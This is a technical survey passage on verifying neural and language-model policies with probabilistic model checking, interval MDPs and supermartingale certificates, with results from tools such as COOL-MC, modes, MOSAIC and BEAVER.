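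Splitting on neurons reduces the number of regions for networks with many inputs, but estimating each region's probability by sampling has the same difficulty with rare failures as plain simulation.

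## What do enumeration and simulation show about neural policies on finite models?

A neural policy chooses a sequence of actions, and each action affects which inputs it receives next. If the environment has a finite number of states, an analyst can compute the network's action in one state at a time instead of bounding its output over whole regions of inputs. Enumeration computes the action for every state the policy can reach, then calculates the failure probability numerically. Simulation computes it only for the states that come up in random runs.

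### Building the policy's chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool of that name that enumerates. The user describes the environment as an MDP in PRISM's modelling language and supplies a trained network. The tool then builds the induced Markov chain:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Give the network a description of the state and read off its action.
3. Look up which states this action can lead to in the MDP, and add them to the chain with their probabilities. Ignore all other actions.
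4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every new state until none are left.

COOL-MC passes the finished chain to Storm, which computes the probability of failure. The method does not analyse the network's internals, so it works for any number of layers and neurons.

Frozen Lake is a small, standard test for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). An agent has to cross a 4-by-4 grid of ice with four holes. It moves in its chosen direction a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The MDP has 17 states and 152 transitions. When one trained network chooses the actions, the resulting chain has 14 states and 34 transitions, and Storm computed a probability of 0.18 that the agent falls into the water.

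Storm can also return the probability of reaching the goal from every other state, which helps to locate the danger. The trained agent always gets safely to a certain square in the third row, but if it slips to the right there, that probability drops from 0.82 to 0.76.

### How much smaller the chain is

Gross has since applied the tool to larger problems. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studies a network that orders platelets, which expire within days, for a blood bank. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) checks a network that chooses drug doses for intensive care patients. A third case study, *COOL-MC* (2026), covers the maintenance of three bridges. The table shows results from these studies and the original paper.

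| Task | States in the MDP | States in the network's chain | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | Never runs out of fuel |
| Stock trading | 14,760 | 130 | Never goes bankrupt |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | Runs out of stock within 200 steps with probability 0.029 |
| Bridge maintenance | 156,579 | 27,856 | A bridge fails within 20 years with probability 0.0355 |
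| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | The patient dies with probability 0.1249 |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 10-by-10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | Collides after 471 steps on average |
| Avoiding two obstacles, 12-by-12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | Storm ran out of memory |

The chain is much smaller than the MDP when the policy controls most of what happens. The blood bank's stock depends directly on the network's orders, and the network never uses seven of the possible order sizes, so the chain has 0.3% of the MDP's states.

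The two obstacles, by contrast, move at random whatever the agent does. An agent and two obstacles can be arranged in 100³ = 1,000,000 ways on a 10-by-10 grid, and the chain contains all of them. Fixing the policy still cut the number of transitions from 119 million to 29 million, which let Storm solve the problem on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory. The full MDP had been too large for that laptop, and on the 12-by-12 grid the chain was too large as well.

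Building the chain takes most of the time. For the 10-by-10 grid, Gross and colleagues needed 52 minutes to build it and less than 4 minutes to solve it.

### Rare events and the best possible policy

In the bridge study, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons decides every year how to maintain each bridge, with a budget that refills every four years. The probability that the network ever uses up its budget is 1.17 · 10⁻⁶, which COOL-MC computed from 27,033 states in 57 seconds. Plain simulation would need about 330 million runs to estimate this probability to within 10%.

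Value iteration can be unreliable for such small numbers if it stops too early. This is less of a concern here because every run ends after 20 years, so a fixed number of iterations is enough. The same is true of the blood bank, where the question covers only 200 steps.

Enumeration can also detect very small differences between policies. In one test, the bridge network received only a rough category for the condition of the first bridge instead of its exact rating, and the failure probability changed from 0.03547 to 0.03542. Separating these two values by simulation would take about 210 million runs for each. The difference has no practical importance, so a rough inspection of that bridge would be enough for this network.

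If the full MDP is small enough, Storm can also compute the best result any policy could achieve. For the bridges, the lowest possible failure probability is zero, so the network's 3.55% is entirely avoidable in this model. For the blood bank, the lowest possible probability of running out is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰, compared with the network's 2.9%. The blood bank comparison is slightly unfair, because the network also had to avoid waste, while a policy that only minimises shortages can ignore waste when ordering.

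The sepsis network achieves the best possible survival probability, 0.8751. This is expected, since Gross first trained it to imitate the optimal policy and then, during further training, replaced any action that wasn't optimal. In 93.4% of states, the input that most affected the network's choice was how much fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the network has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That strategy is optimal in this model but might fail with patients the model doesn't describe well.

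PCTL can also express more detailed questions. Gross computed the probability that the blood bank runs out without ever having had fewer than five units in stock before. It was 0.015, about half of all shortages. In these cases, one day of high demand uses up a stock that seemed safe, so the staff would get no warning.

### Policies that choose at random

The original version of COOL-MC modelled the network as always taking its most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extends the tool to policies that draw an action at random. For each state, the tool now adds the successors of every action that has a nonzero probability, weighted by that probability.

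They compared the two versions on three simple games:

| Question | States (top action only / all actions) | Probability (top / all) | Time (top / all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does the chicken cross the road? | 123 / 496 | 0.7 / 0.7 | 2.5 s / 11 s |
| Avoidance: does the agent collide within 100 steps? | 625 / 15,625 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 1.5 s / 22 min |
| Crazy Climber: does a falling object ever hit the climber? | 8,192 / 40,960 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 2.4 min / 22 min |

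With all actions included, the chain has the same number of states as the full MDP in all three games. A network's output layer normally gives every action a nonzero probability, so a policy that samples from it can reach any state that any other policy can reach. Building only the policy's own chain then loses its main advantage.

Crazy Climber shows why the analyst can't ignore unlikely actions. The network is never hit if it always takes its top action, but it is certain to be hit eventually if it samples its actions. The contrast is so extreme partly because the question has no time limit, and over an endless game even a small chance of a bad move at each step adds up to certainty. Computing the probability of a hit within the first thousand steps would show how serious the problem is in practice.

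### Language models as policies

A language model can also act as a policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) adds two small programs to COOL-MC for this purpose. The first turns a state, such as a taxi's position and remaining fuel, into a prompt with the question of what to do next. The second reads an action from the language model's answer, or uses a default action if it can't find a valid one. The prompt contains only the current state, not earlier moves. A fixed random seed ensures that the same prompt always gets the same answer, so each state has only one action.

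The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. On Frozen Lake, four of them fell into the water with probability 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.18 for the trained network. In the taxi task, three of the five were certain to run out of fuel. These models were small, and much stronger ones are now available, so the results are better evidence about the method than about what language models can do.

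Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model never fell into the water on Frozen Lake, and its Markov chain had only four states. Given the positions of the holes, this can only happen if the model always outputs "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge forever, never reaching the goal. To rule out such a policy, the analyst also has to check the probability of reaching the goal.

The guarantee applies to the whole combination of prompt wording, model, seed and the program that reads the answers. For example, DeepSeek's model never ran out of fuel in the taxi task, but its chain had only six states and two of its answers were invalid, so the default action may partly explain the result.

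The number of states limits verification much more with language models because each query is slow. The DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours to produce a chain of 17 states for Frozen Lake. It didn't finish the stock-trading task within five hours. The trained networks needed less than a second for either task.

In a newer approach, a language model doesn't choose the actions itself but writes a small network that does. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gave two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a description of the environment and asked them to write all the weights of a policy network as numbers. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule. For example, if f is the amount of fuel in whole units,

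ReLU(f − 3) − ReLU(f − 4)

is 1 when the taxi has at least four units and 0 otherwise. Storm then checks the network, and the language model revises the weights if the result isn't good enough.

In all 18 runs on Frozen Lake, a taxi task and stock trading, the first network already reached the best possible probability. On Frozen Lake, that is a 0.822 chance of reaching the goal, about the same as for the network from the original COOL-MC paper. The environments had at most 16,496 states and the networks at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, so whether the method works on larger problems is still unknown.

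A network's accuracy, measured as the share of states in which it chooses an optimal action, can be a poor guide to whether it meets a requirement. Two taxi networks chose optimally in only 39% of states but still completed both of their jobs with probability 1, because all their mistakes were in states that the taxi never reached. Another network chose optimally in 98.4% of states but had probability 0 of meeting a safety requirement, which was to finish two jobs without ever having less than four units of fuel while carrying a passenger. One wrong choice on the taxi's route is enough to violate such a requirement.

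A verified result can also fail to carry over to a slightly different task. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. The two that failed made their mistakes in states that occur only after the second job, where the first check had stopped.

### Simulating a network on Racetrack

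Timo Gros and colleagues (not Dennis Gross, who developed COOL-MC) use simulation instead. Their method, deep statistical model checking, connects a trained network to modes, a statistical model checker. At every step of a simulated run, modes sends the current state to the network and carries out the action the network returns.

They tested it on the driving game Racetrack. The vehicle has nine actions, which change its speed by at most one unit in each direction. To imitate a slippery road, they made each action fail with a probability of 20%, leaving the vehicle's speed and direction unchanged. The network has two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its 15 inputs describe the vehicle's position, speed, and distances to the walls and the goal.

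For each square of the map, modes simulated a vehicle starting there from rest and estimated its probability of crashing, with an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. Plotted on the map, these estimates show where the network drives badly. On the smallest of three maps, the crash probability was mostly below 0.1. On the other two, it was above 0.5 in significant parts of the track, so an error of 0.01 was more than small enough to reveal the problem.

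They also estimated the probability of reaching the goal, because a vehicle can avoid crashing by never moving. In training, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles when the penalty for crashing was too high.

Gros and colleagues then stress-tested the network by raising the probability that an action fails from 20% to 50%, without retraining. Even the best policy can't always reach the goal under these conditions, so a low success rate alone wouldn't show that the network was at fault. They therefore used mcsta, a numerical model checker, to compute the highest possible probability of reaching the goal from each square. The network came close to this optimum only near the goal line. On most of the track it did clearly worse, so a better policy could have reached the goal more often.

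### Weak regions that the learning curve hides

During training, engineers usually watch the learning curve, which shows the average reward. On one of the larger maps, this average rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training runs, so an engineer relying on it would have chosen the later network. The simulations showed that the later network was better overall, but that its chance of reaching the goal had dropped below 0.25 in an area near the start. The average still rose because small gains in many other places outweighed this large loss.

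On a ring-shaped map, where the vehicle can take either of two routes to the goal, Gros and colleagues found a similar problem. One network, trained only from the starting line, happened to succeed first on the lower route and hardly explored the upper one after that. It therefore failed when the vehicle was placed in the upper part of the ring. Starting the training runs from random squares solved the problem. Neither the problem nor the solution was visible in the learning curve.

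The method is useful during training as well as afterwards. CPEC's project web page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a follow-up that runs the simulations at regular intervals during training, then focuses further training on the regions where the network is weakest. This significantly improved the network's performance in those regions.

### How the cost of simulation grows

To test how the method scales, Gros and colleagues divided each square of a map into up to 25 smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million MDP states. The number of runs needed per starting square barely rose, because it depends on how much the outcomes vary rather than on the number of states. The time per starting square grew linearly with the size of the map, mainly because each run took more steps.

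The number of runs needed depended heavily on how well the network had been trained. An untrained network almost always crashes and a well-trained one almost always reaches the goal, so a few runs are enough for either. Half-trained networks were the hardest to analyse because they succeed about as often as they fail. A simple hand-written driving program also needed more runs than the trained network, because it took more risks and so its results varied more.

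The whole study took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years on a single processor. It covered many networks and map sizes and repeated the analysis for every starting square, so checking one network from one starting square takes far less time. The work is also easy to divide among many computers.

The number of runs in these tests depended on the results, and some rules for stopping early make the true confidence lower than the stated 95%. This hardly matters for crash probabilities above 0.5, but an analyst claiming that a policy meets a strict safety limit would need a stopping rule with a proven guarantee.

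### Choosing between them

Simulation's main weakness is its limited precision. With an error of 0.01, it can't distinguish a crash probability of 0.001 from zero, although a vehicle with that probability of crashing on each trip would crash about once in a thousand trips. Enumeration can easily distinguish the two if the chain fits in memory. If it doesn't, simulation may be the only option.

Which method is faster depends partly on how many starting points the analyst needs to check. For one starting point, simulation needs at most about 10,000 runs for an error of 0.01, however large the model is. Mapping the whole track requires a new set of runs for each square. A numerical solver would only have to solve the chain once, because one solution gives the probabilities from all states.

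A rough estimate suggests enumeration might have been possible even on the largest version of Racetrack. Each action has only two outcomes, so a chain of 150 million states would need at most about 15 gigabytes. COOL-MC needed about 3 milliseconds per state to build the chain for the 10-by-10 grid, and at that rate the larger chain would take just over five days. The result would also be precise enough to show crash probabilities far below 0.01. A second vehicle, however, would multiply the number of states many times over and rule out enumeration, while the simulation would only have to track one more vehicle.

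The tools also differ in what they do when the network chooses an action that isn't available. COOL-MC replaces it with the first available one, whereas modes moves the run into a "stalled" state, so the analyst can measure how often this happens. With COOL-MC, an apparently safe result may depend on the replacement actions, and the result applies only if the real system handles such errors in the same way.

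Both methods need a model of the environment, which is often harder to obtain than the network. Mazouni and colleagues note that deep statistical model checking treats the network as a black box but requires an executable formal model of the task. In principle, simulation has weaker requirements, because the model only has to produce one random next state at a time, while enumeration needs every possible next state and its probability. A simulator can also store the earlier steps of a run. In COOL-MC, a policy that uses its past observations would need them as part of the state, which can make the chain much larger. COOL-MC also requires a finite set of states and actions, so an engineer would first have to round a continuous quantity, such as a car's speed, to a limited number of values.

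## How are neural policies with continuous states given guarantees?

Rounding a car's speed to whole numbers would give COOL-MC a finite model, but the computed probability would then apply to that model, not to the real car. Two speeds that round to the same number can lead to different actions, and only one of those actions might cause a crash. A guarantee for the real car has to cover the speeds between whole numbers too.

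Enumeration can still handle a single starting state. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if each action has finitely many outcomes, a run can reach only finitely many states in a fixed number of steps. With two outcomes per step, there are at most 128 possible states after seven steps. But an engineer usually wants a result that covers every possible starting state, and there are infinitely many of those.

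There are two main ways to cover every state in a continuous state space. One is to divide the space into regions and treat each as a single state of a finite model. The other is to find a function, called a certificate, whose existence proves that failures are unlikely.

### Regions and interval MDPs

Suppose a region contains every state in which a robot is between 1 and 2 metres from a hazard. The probability of crashing in the next step depends on the exact distance, so it varies across the region. An interval MDP stores the lowest and highest probability for each transition. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes both ordinary and interval MDPs as finite models for random systems with continuous states.

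Take the robot that crosses a room, and suppose its crash probability near the hazard is only known to lie between 0.008 and 0.012. The probability of returning to "clear" then lies between 0.988 and 0.992. To find the highest overall crash probability, the solver first gives each next state its lowest probability, then assigns what is left to the worst next states. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.996, and the remaining 0.004 goes to the crash. The equations become

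x = 0.1y

y = 0.012 + 0.988x

and the solution is x = 1/751, or about 0.00133. If the remaining 0.004 goes to "clear" instead, x is 1/1126, or about 0.00089. The true probability lies between these two values, even if the crash probability changes from one visit to the next.

Uncertainty grows quickly when it affects several steps. If the probability of drifting from "clear" to the hazard is also uncertain by 20% (between 0.08 and 0.12), the overall crash probability lies between 0.00070 and 0.00163. The upper limit is 2.4 times the lower one, instead of 1.5 times.

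### MOSAIC

Bacci and Parker's 2020 method, MOSAIC, handles policies that always choose the same action in the same state. The environment is deterministic too, and chance enters only through faults. In their tests, the controller carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a box of possible initial states.
2. Split the box until the network chooses the same action everywhere in each part. This uses branch and bound with guaranteed limits on the network's outputs.
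3. For each part, and for each way the action might turn out, compute a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat this for the new boxes up to the time limit. If a box touches a failure state, count the whole box as a failure.
5. Let PRISM compute the highest failure probability in the resulting MDP.

The choices in this MDP represent parts of a box, not decisions by the policy, because the analysis does not track which part the system is in. Taking the maximum over these choices covers the worst case, so the result is an upper bound on the true failure probability.

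For example, suppose a robot starts between 0 and 1 metres along a track. Its network moves it 0.4 metres to the right from any position below 0.5, and 0.4 metres to the left otherwise. It fails if it passes 1.2 metres. From positions below 0.5, a doubled action takes it to between 0.8 and 1.3 metres. Because this range extends past 1.2, the one-step bound is 0.2 for all of these positions, although only those above 0.4 can fail. Splitting them at 0.4 lowers the bound to 0 for positions up to 0.4.

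MOSAIC refines its results in this way, by splitting the initial boxes with the highest bounds and analysing the pieces again. Bacci and Parker tested it on networks with three layers of 64 neurons. One network balanced a pendulum, whose state is an angle and a speed, and the other balanced a pole on a moving cart, whose state has four variables. Both analyses covered seven time steps. The pendulum analysis used up to 225,000 abstract states and took about 50 minutes, and the cart analysis used up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes. For part of the pendulum's starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was 0, which proves that no failure can happen within seven steps of starting there.

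### Policies with varying action probabilities

Splitting the state space until the policy behaves identically throughout each part no longer works if the policy chooses its actions at random, because the action probabilities usually change continuously from state to state. Bacci and Parker's second method, from *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore computes a range for each action's probability within each part and uses these ranges to build an interval MDP.

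The ranges come from mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a quantity under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a 0-or-1 variable indicating whether its input is negative. The optimiser then finds the highest and lowest scores the network can give each action anywhere in the region.

An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its maximum and all the others are at their minimum. Suppose the score of "brake" lies between 1 and 2, and the score of "accelerate" between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking is then at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 and at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62. These limits always hold but may be wider than necessary, because the extreme scores might not occur in the same state.

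If the probability range for any action is wider than a chosen threshold, the method splits the region. To save time, it first runs the network on 1,000 random states from the region. If their action probabilities already differ by more than the threshold, it can split the region without running the optimiser. The samples also help it choose a cut that keeps states with similar action probabilities together. An extended version of PRISM solves the finished interval MDP.

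The regions can be rectangles, octagons or more general shapes with flat sides. The method can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it, which saves time but loses precision. The table shows some of the results for networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons:

| Task | Steps | Regions | Range threshold | Merging | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
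| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Keep a ball bouncing | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Follow a car | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Follow a car | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Follow a car | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

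The first three rows describe the same policy from the same starting states. Its true failure probability is 0, but the analysis with rectangles and merging gave an upper bound of 0.63. A high bound may therefore result more from imprecision in the analysis than from the policy's behaviour. The method gives no lower bound, so an engineer who sees 0.057 for the pendulum can't tell whether the policy ever fails.

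The time limits in the table are generally the longest the method could handle within three hours. Most of that time went into building the model rather than solving it.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, analysed a larger problem, an aircraft collision avoidance system that gives the pilot advice such as "do not climb" once a second. The original policy is a large table of numbers. Nine neural networks, one for each possible previous piece of advice, approximate it with only a thousandth of the storage. Each network has five hidden layers of 25 neurons. The inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. A near mid-air collision occurs if the aircraft are also within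 100 feet vertically at that time.

The aircraft's accelerations are random. After most kinds of advice, the pilot accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time, and the other aircraft does not try to avoid a collision.

Katz and colleagues cut the input space into cells and use a neural network verifier to find every piece of advice that the network could give in each cell. The model checker then assumes that the network gives the worst of this advice and that, for each random acceleration, the aircraft end up in the worst cell they could reach.

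Small cells are essential, as a simplified test with the other aircraft descending at a fixed 90 feet per second shows. The bounds apply 40 seconds before the aircraft meet:

| Where the method cuts cells | Cells | Time | Upper bound on collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's advice changes | 340,000 | 3 minutes | 1.0 |
| Also where possible next cells differ in risk by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 9 minutes | 0.372 |
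| The same, with a limit of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 26 minutes | 0.0305 |
| Also where possible advice differs in risk by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 106 minutes | 0.0268 |

With large cells, the analysis in effect lets the aircraft jump to the most dangerous point of their cell every second. Over 40 seconds, these jumps can turn a harmless encounter into a collision, so the first bound is useless even though it is correct.

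For the full problem, Katz and colleagues compared three estimates of the collision probability: model checking of the original table, 1,000 simulated runs of the network from each starting point, and the guaranteed bound for the network. With both aircraft in level flight and 40 seconds to go, the guaranteed bound was 0.0473. They plot the other two estimates without giving figures, but both curves are fairly close to the bound and never rise above it.

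The simulations and the bound describe the same networks, so the gap between them comes from the two worst-case assumptions and from sampling error. With 1,000 runs, a true probability of 0.03 would typically give an estimate between 0.02 and 0.04. The gap between the table and the bound is harder to interpret because it also includes any real difference between the table's advice and the networks'. The table's figure isn't a guaranteed limit either, because Katz and colleagues had to interpolate between its entries.

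Over all starting states with 40 seconds to go, the highest bound was 0.0605. It applies when both aircraft are descending fast and the other one is about 660 feet below. The analysis took about 10 days on nine processor cores. Early in the project, the method also exposed an error in how the networks' policy had been generated, which might otherwise have been easy to overlook.

A bound of 0.0473 is about one collision in 21 encounters. It applies to the most dangerous altitude difference and a deliberately pessimistic model of the pilot, so it is not a forecast of accident rates.

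### Certificates

A certificate is a function V that gives every state a number of at least 0. It has to meet two conditions:

V(s) ≥ 1 for every failure state s

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) for every other state s

E[V(s′)] is the average value of V after the next step. A random quantity that never rises on average is called a supermartingale, so these functions are called supermartingale certificates. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026) prove in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* that if both conditions hold, the probability of ever failing from state s is at most V(s).

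The bound follows by induction on the number of steps. The probability of failing within 0 steps is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere, so it is at most V. Now suppose that the probability of failing within k steps is at most V in every state. From a non-failure state s, the probability of failing within k + 1 steps is the average, over the possible next states s′, of the probability of failing within k steps from s′. That average is at most E[V(s′)], which is at most V(s). The bound therefore holds for any number of steps.

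For the robot crossing the room, the values V that optimistic value iteration accepted as an upper limit form a certificate. V is 1 after a crash and 0 at the goal. With continuous states, V has to be a formula or a neural network instead of a list of numbers.

A formula can prove that a failure is extremely rare. In one of Abate and colleagues' test programs, a robot starts at position 10 and moves 2 units left or 1 unit right at each step, with equal probability. It stops safely below 0 and fails above 100. Let φ be the golden ratio, about 1.618, and let

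V(x) = φ^(x − 100)

Each step multiplies V by either φ or 1/φ². These factors average exactly 1, so V stays the same on average and is a valid certificate. V starts at φ⁻⁹⁰, so the failure probability is at most 1.6 · 10⁻¹⁹, which is too small to establish by plain simulation.

### Training and checking a certificate

Few systems are simple enough to find a certificate by hand, so Abate and colleagues train a neural network to serve as V. The training penalises values below 1 in failure states and values that rise on average elsewhere. It also rewards low values in the starting states, because those values become the bound.

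Training uses only a sample of states, so a solver searches all states for one that violates a condition. If it finds one, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. If it proves that none exists, the certificate is valid. The guarantee depends only on this final check, so it doesn't matter how the network was trained.

On 17 short programs that simulated moving robots or unreliable hardware, this method took between 6 seconds and about 4 minutes per program. For a robot walking along a cliff, the bound on the probability of falling was about 0.055, compared with 0.455 from an older method that only considers linear functions. The older method took less than half a second on every program it could solve, and it gave slightly better bounds on the simplest ones.

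For the robot that starts at position 10, the trained certificates gave an average bound of about 0.027, and the linear method gave 0.099. Both bounds are correct, but even the lower one is more than 10¹⁷ times too high. The trained network had only three neurons, so its output consisted of a few straight pieces, which can't closely match a curve that shrinks by a constant factor at every step.

### Certificates for neural policies

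*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) uses certificates to verify neural policies that must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a function V that assigns a nonnegative number to each state. To prove that a policy succeeds with probability at least ρ, V must be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in every unsafe state. Until the run reaches the target, V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount per step. For ρ = 0.99, a run can only become unsafe if V rises from at most 1 to at least 100, which happens with probability at most 1%. The average decrease also rules out runs that continue forever without reaching the target or an unsafe state.

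*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) explains why high probabilities are difficult for this method. Although the proof needs no grid, the verifier uses one to check V. It tests V at the centre of each small cell and uses a limit on how steeply V can change, called a Lipschitz constant, to extend the result to the rest of the cell. For ρ = 0.999999, V has to rise from 1 at the starting states to a million at the unsafe ones. A function this steep requires extremely small cells.

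They solve this by training the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. (For the robot that starts at position 10, the logarithm of the ideal certificate is a straight line.) In one of their examples, with ρ = 0.9999, the cells can be more than 60 times wider in each dimension. They also compute tighter Lipschitz constants.

With both improvements, Badings and colleagues proved success probabilities of 99.9999% on all four of their problems with two state variables, in about 40 to 180 seconds on average. On the pendulum, their version of the earlier method took 12 minutes to prove 80% and could not reliably prove 90% within half an hour. Showing 99.9999% by simulation would take 3 million runs without a failure for a single starting state, while the certificate covers all starting states and has no sampling error.

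However, training changes the policy as well as the certificate. The guarantee therefore applies to the adjusted policy, which may perform differently from the original. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which covers continuous-time systems, notes that existing neural policies often fail to achieve high success probabilities. Engineers then retrain them and try again, without clear guidance on what to improve.

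Other recent work tries to make certificates easier to find. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a condition suited to environments that the learner can only observe from outside. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows that reinforcement learning can produce a certificate as a by-product. Many learning methods estimate a value function, which is the expected total of future rewards from each state, with later rewards counting for less. With suitable rewards, subtracting this function from a constant gives a valid certificate. So far, this only works for requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, and the experiments used small grid worlds in which PRISM could confirm the results.

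### How the cost grows

The main experiments were all small by the standards of modern neural networks:

| Method | State variables | Time horizon | Hidden layers | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 2–4 | 7 steps | 3 × 64 neurons | 30–50 minutes |
| Interval MDPs for random policies | 2–4 | 6–20 steps | 2 × 32 or 2 × 64 | 1 minute to 3 hours |
| Collision avoidance | 4, plus the previous advice | 40 steps | 5 × 25, in nine networks | 10 days |
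| Logarithmic certificates | 2–4 | Unlimited | 3 × 128 | 40 seconds to 90 minutes |

The number of state variables limits these methods most, for the same reason that the number of inputs limits branch and bound. Cutting only where necessary helps. Katz and colleagues needed less than 5% of the cells of a uniform grid in their simplified test, but they still expect computation to grow exponentially in the worst case, and they rule out controllers that take images as input. Badings and colleagues reached 99.9999% on one of two problems with three variables and 99.99% on the other. With four variables, they proved 99.99% in only 5 of 10 attempts, each taking up to 90 minutes.

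Longer time horizons affect the methods differently. MOSAIC and its successor create new regions at every step, so the model keeps growing. The collision avoidance method reuses the same cells, but its worst-case assumptions add up over time. A certificate covers unlimited time without extra computation. But if there is a small chance of failure at every step, as in the game Crazy Climber, failure eventually becomes certain, and no certificate can bound its probability below 1. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) allows the certificate to change with time, so that it can prove bounds for a fixed period.

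Larger networks make every method slower or less precise. In mixed-integer programming, each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. Simple Lipschitz bounds multiply the layers' limits together, so they usually become looser as a network gets deeper. Solvers like the one Abate and colleagues use can check a certificate without a grid, but Badings and colleagues note that such solvers don't scale to large networks. The certificates in Abate and colleagues' tests had at most four neurons.

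## Can a language model's outputs be enumerated well enough to bound harm?

If a language model's answers are limited in length, it has finitely many possible outputs, and in principle an analyst could check them all. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible texts of 32 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish with almost no probability. Prefix enumeration therefore checks only the likely outputs and records how much probability it has left out.

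### The accounting

The outputs form a tree that starts from the empty answer and adds one token at each branch. A prefix is a partly written answer. A forward pass, which means running the model once on a prefix, gives the probability of every possible next token. The verifier works as follows:

1. Choose a prefix and run the model on it.
2. Multiply the prefix's probability by the probability of each next token. This gives the probabilities of all prefixes that are one token longer.
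3. If any of these is a finished answer, let the oracle classify it as a violation or not.
4. Repeat until time runs out.

Everything the verifier has not yet classified is unresolved mass, and its total is the width of the bound.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a request to list some files with a shell command. An answer is a violation if it contains `rm`, which deletes files, or either of two other forbidden strings. The most likely first words are `ls` (0.60), `echo` (0.15) and `rm` (0.12). After eight forward passes, the verifier has found harmless commands with a total probability of 0.58 and one command that deletes a folder, with probability 0.09. The other 0.33 is unresolved, so the probability of a violation is between 0.09 and 0.42.

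If later text cannot undo a violation, the verifier can classify all answers that begin with a forbidden word together, without following their continuations. In the example, this raises the lower bound to 0.17 and takes five forward passes instead of eight. The shortcut would be wrong for an oracle that judges the whole answer, because an alarming first sentence may turn out to be part of a warning.

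### Why long answers are harder

Suppose the most likely next token always has probability 0.9. The most likely 32-token answer then has probability 0.9³² ≈ 0.034. The most likely 200-token answer, which is about 150 words, has probability 0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 7 · 10⁻¹⁰.

The rest of the probability belongs to answers that depart from the most likely token at least once. Even with only one alternative at each step, a verifier checking 32-token answers must enumerate about 3,400 of them to cover half of the probability, 230,000 to cover 90%, and 6.6 million to cover 99%. For 200-token answers, it must enumerate around 10²⁷ to cover half.

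*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures this spread with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, or about 1.38 in the example above. Raising it to the power of the answer's length in tokens gives a rough count of the plausible answers, which is 33,000 for 32 tokens and 10²⁸ for 200.

The branching factor depends on the model's training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that alignment, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, sharply concentrates probability on fewer possible next tokens early in the answer. Step-by-step reasoning extends this effect to later positions. Chat models' outputs are therefore easier to enumerate than those of raw models, but even a branching factor of 1.1 gives 190 million plausible answers of 200 tokens.

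### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) made what they believe was the first attempt to check PCTL properties of generated text. At each step, their tool keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen share α, but never more than k tokens. All the other tokens lead to a single end state. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the property holds in this reduced Markov chain.

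A few tokens usually account for a large share of the probability. For Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability above 90% on average across 153 sample prompts.

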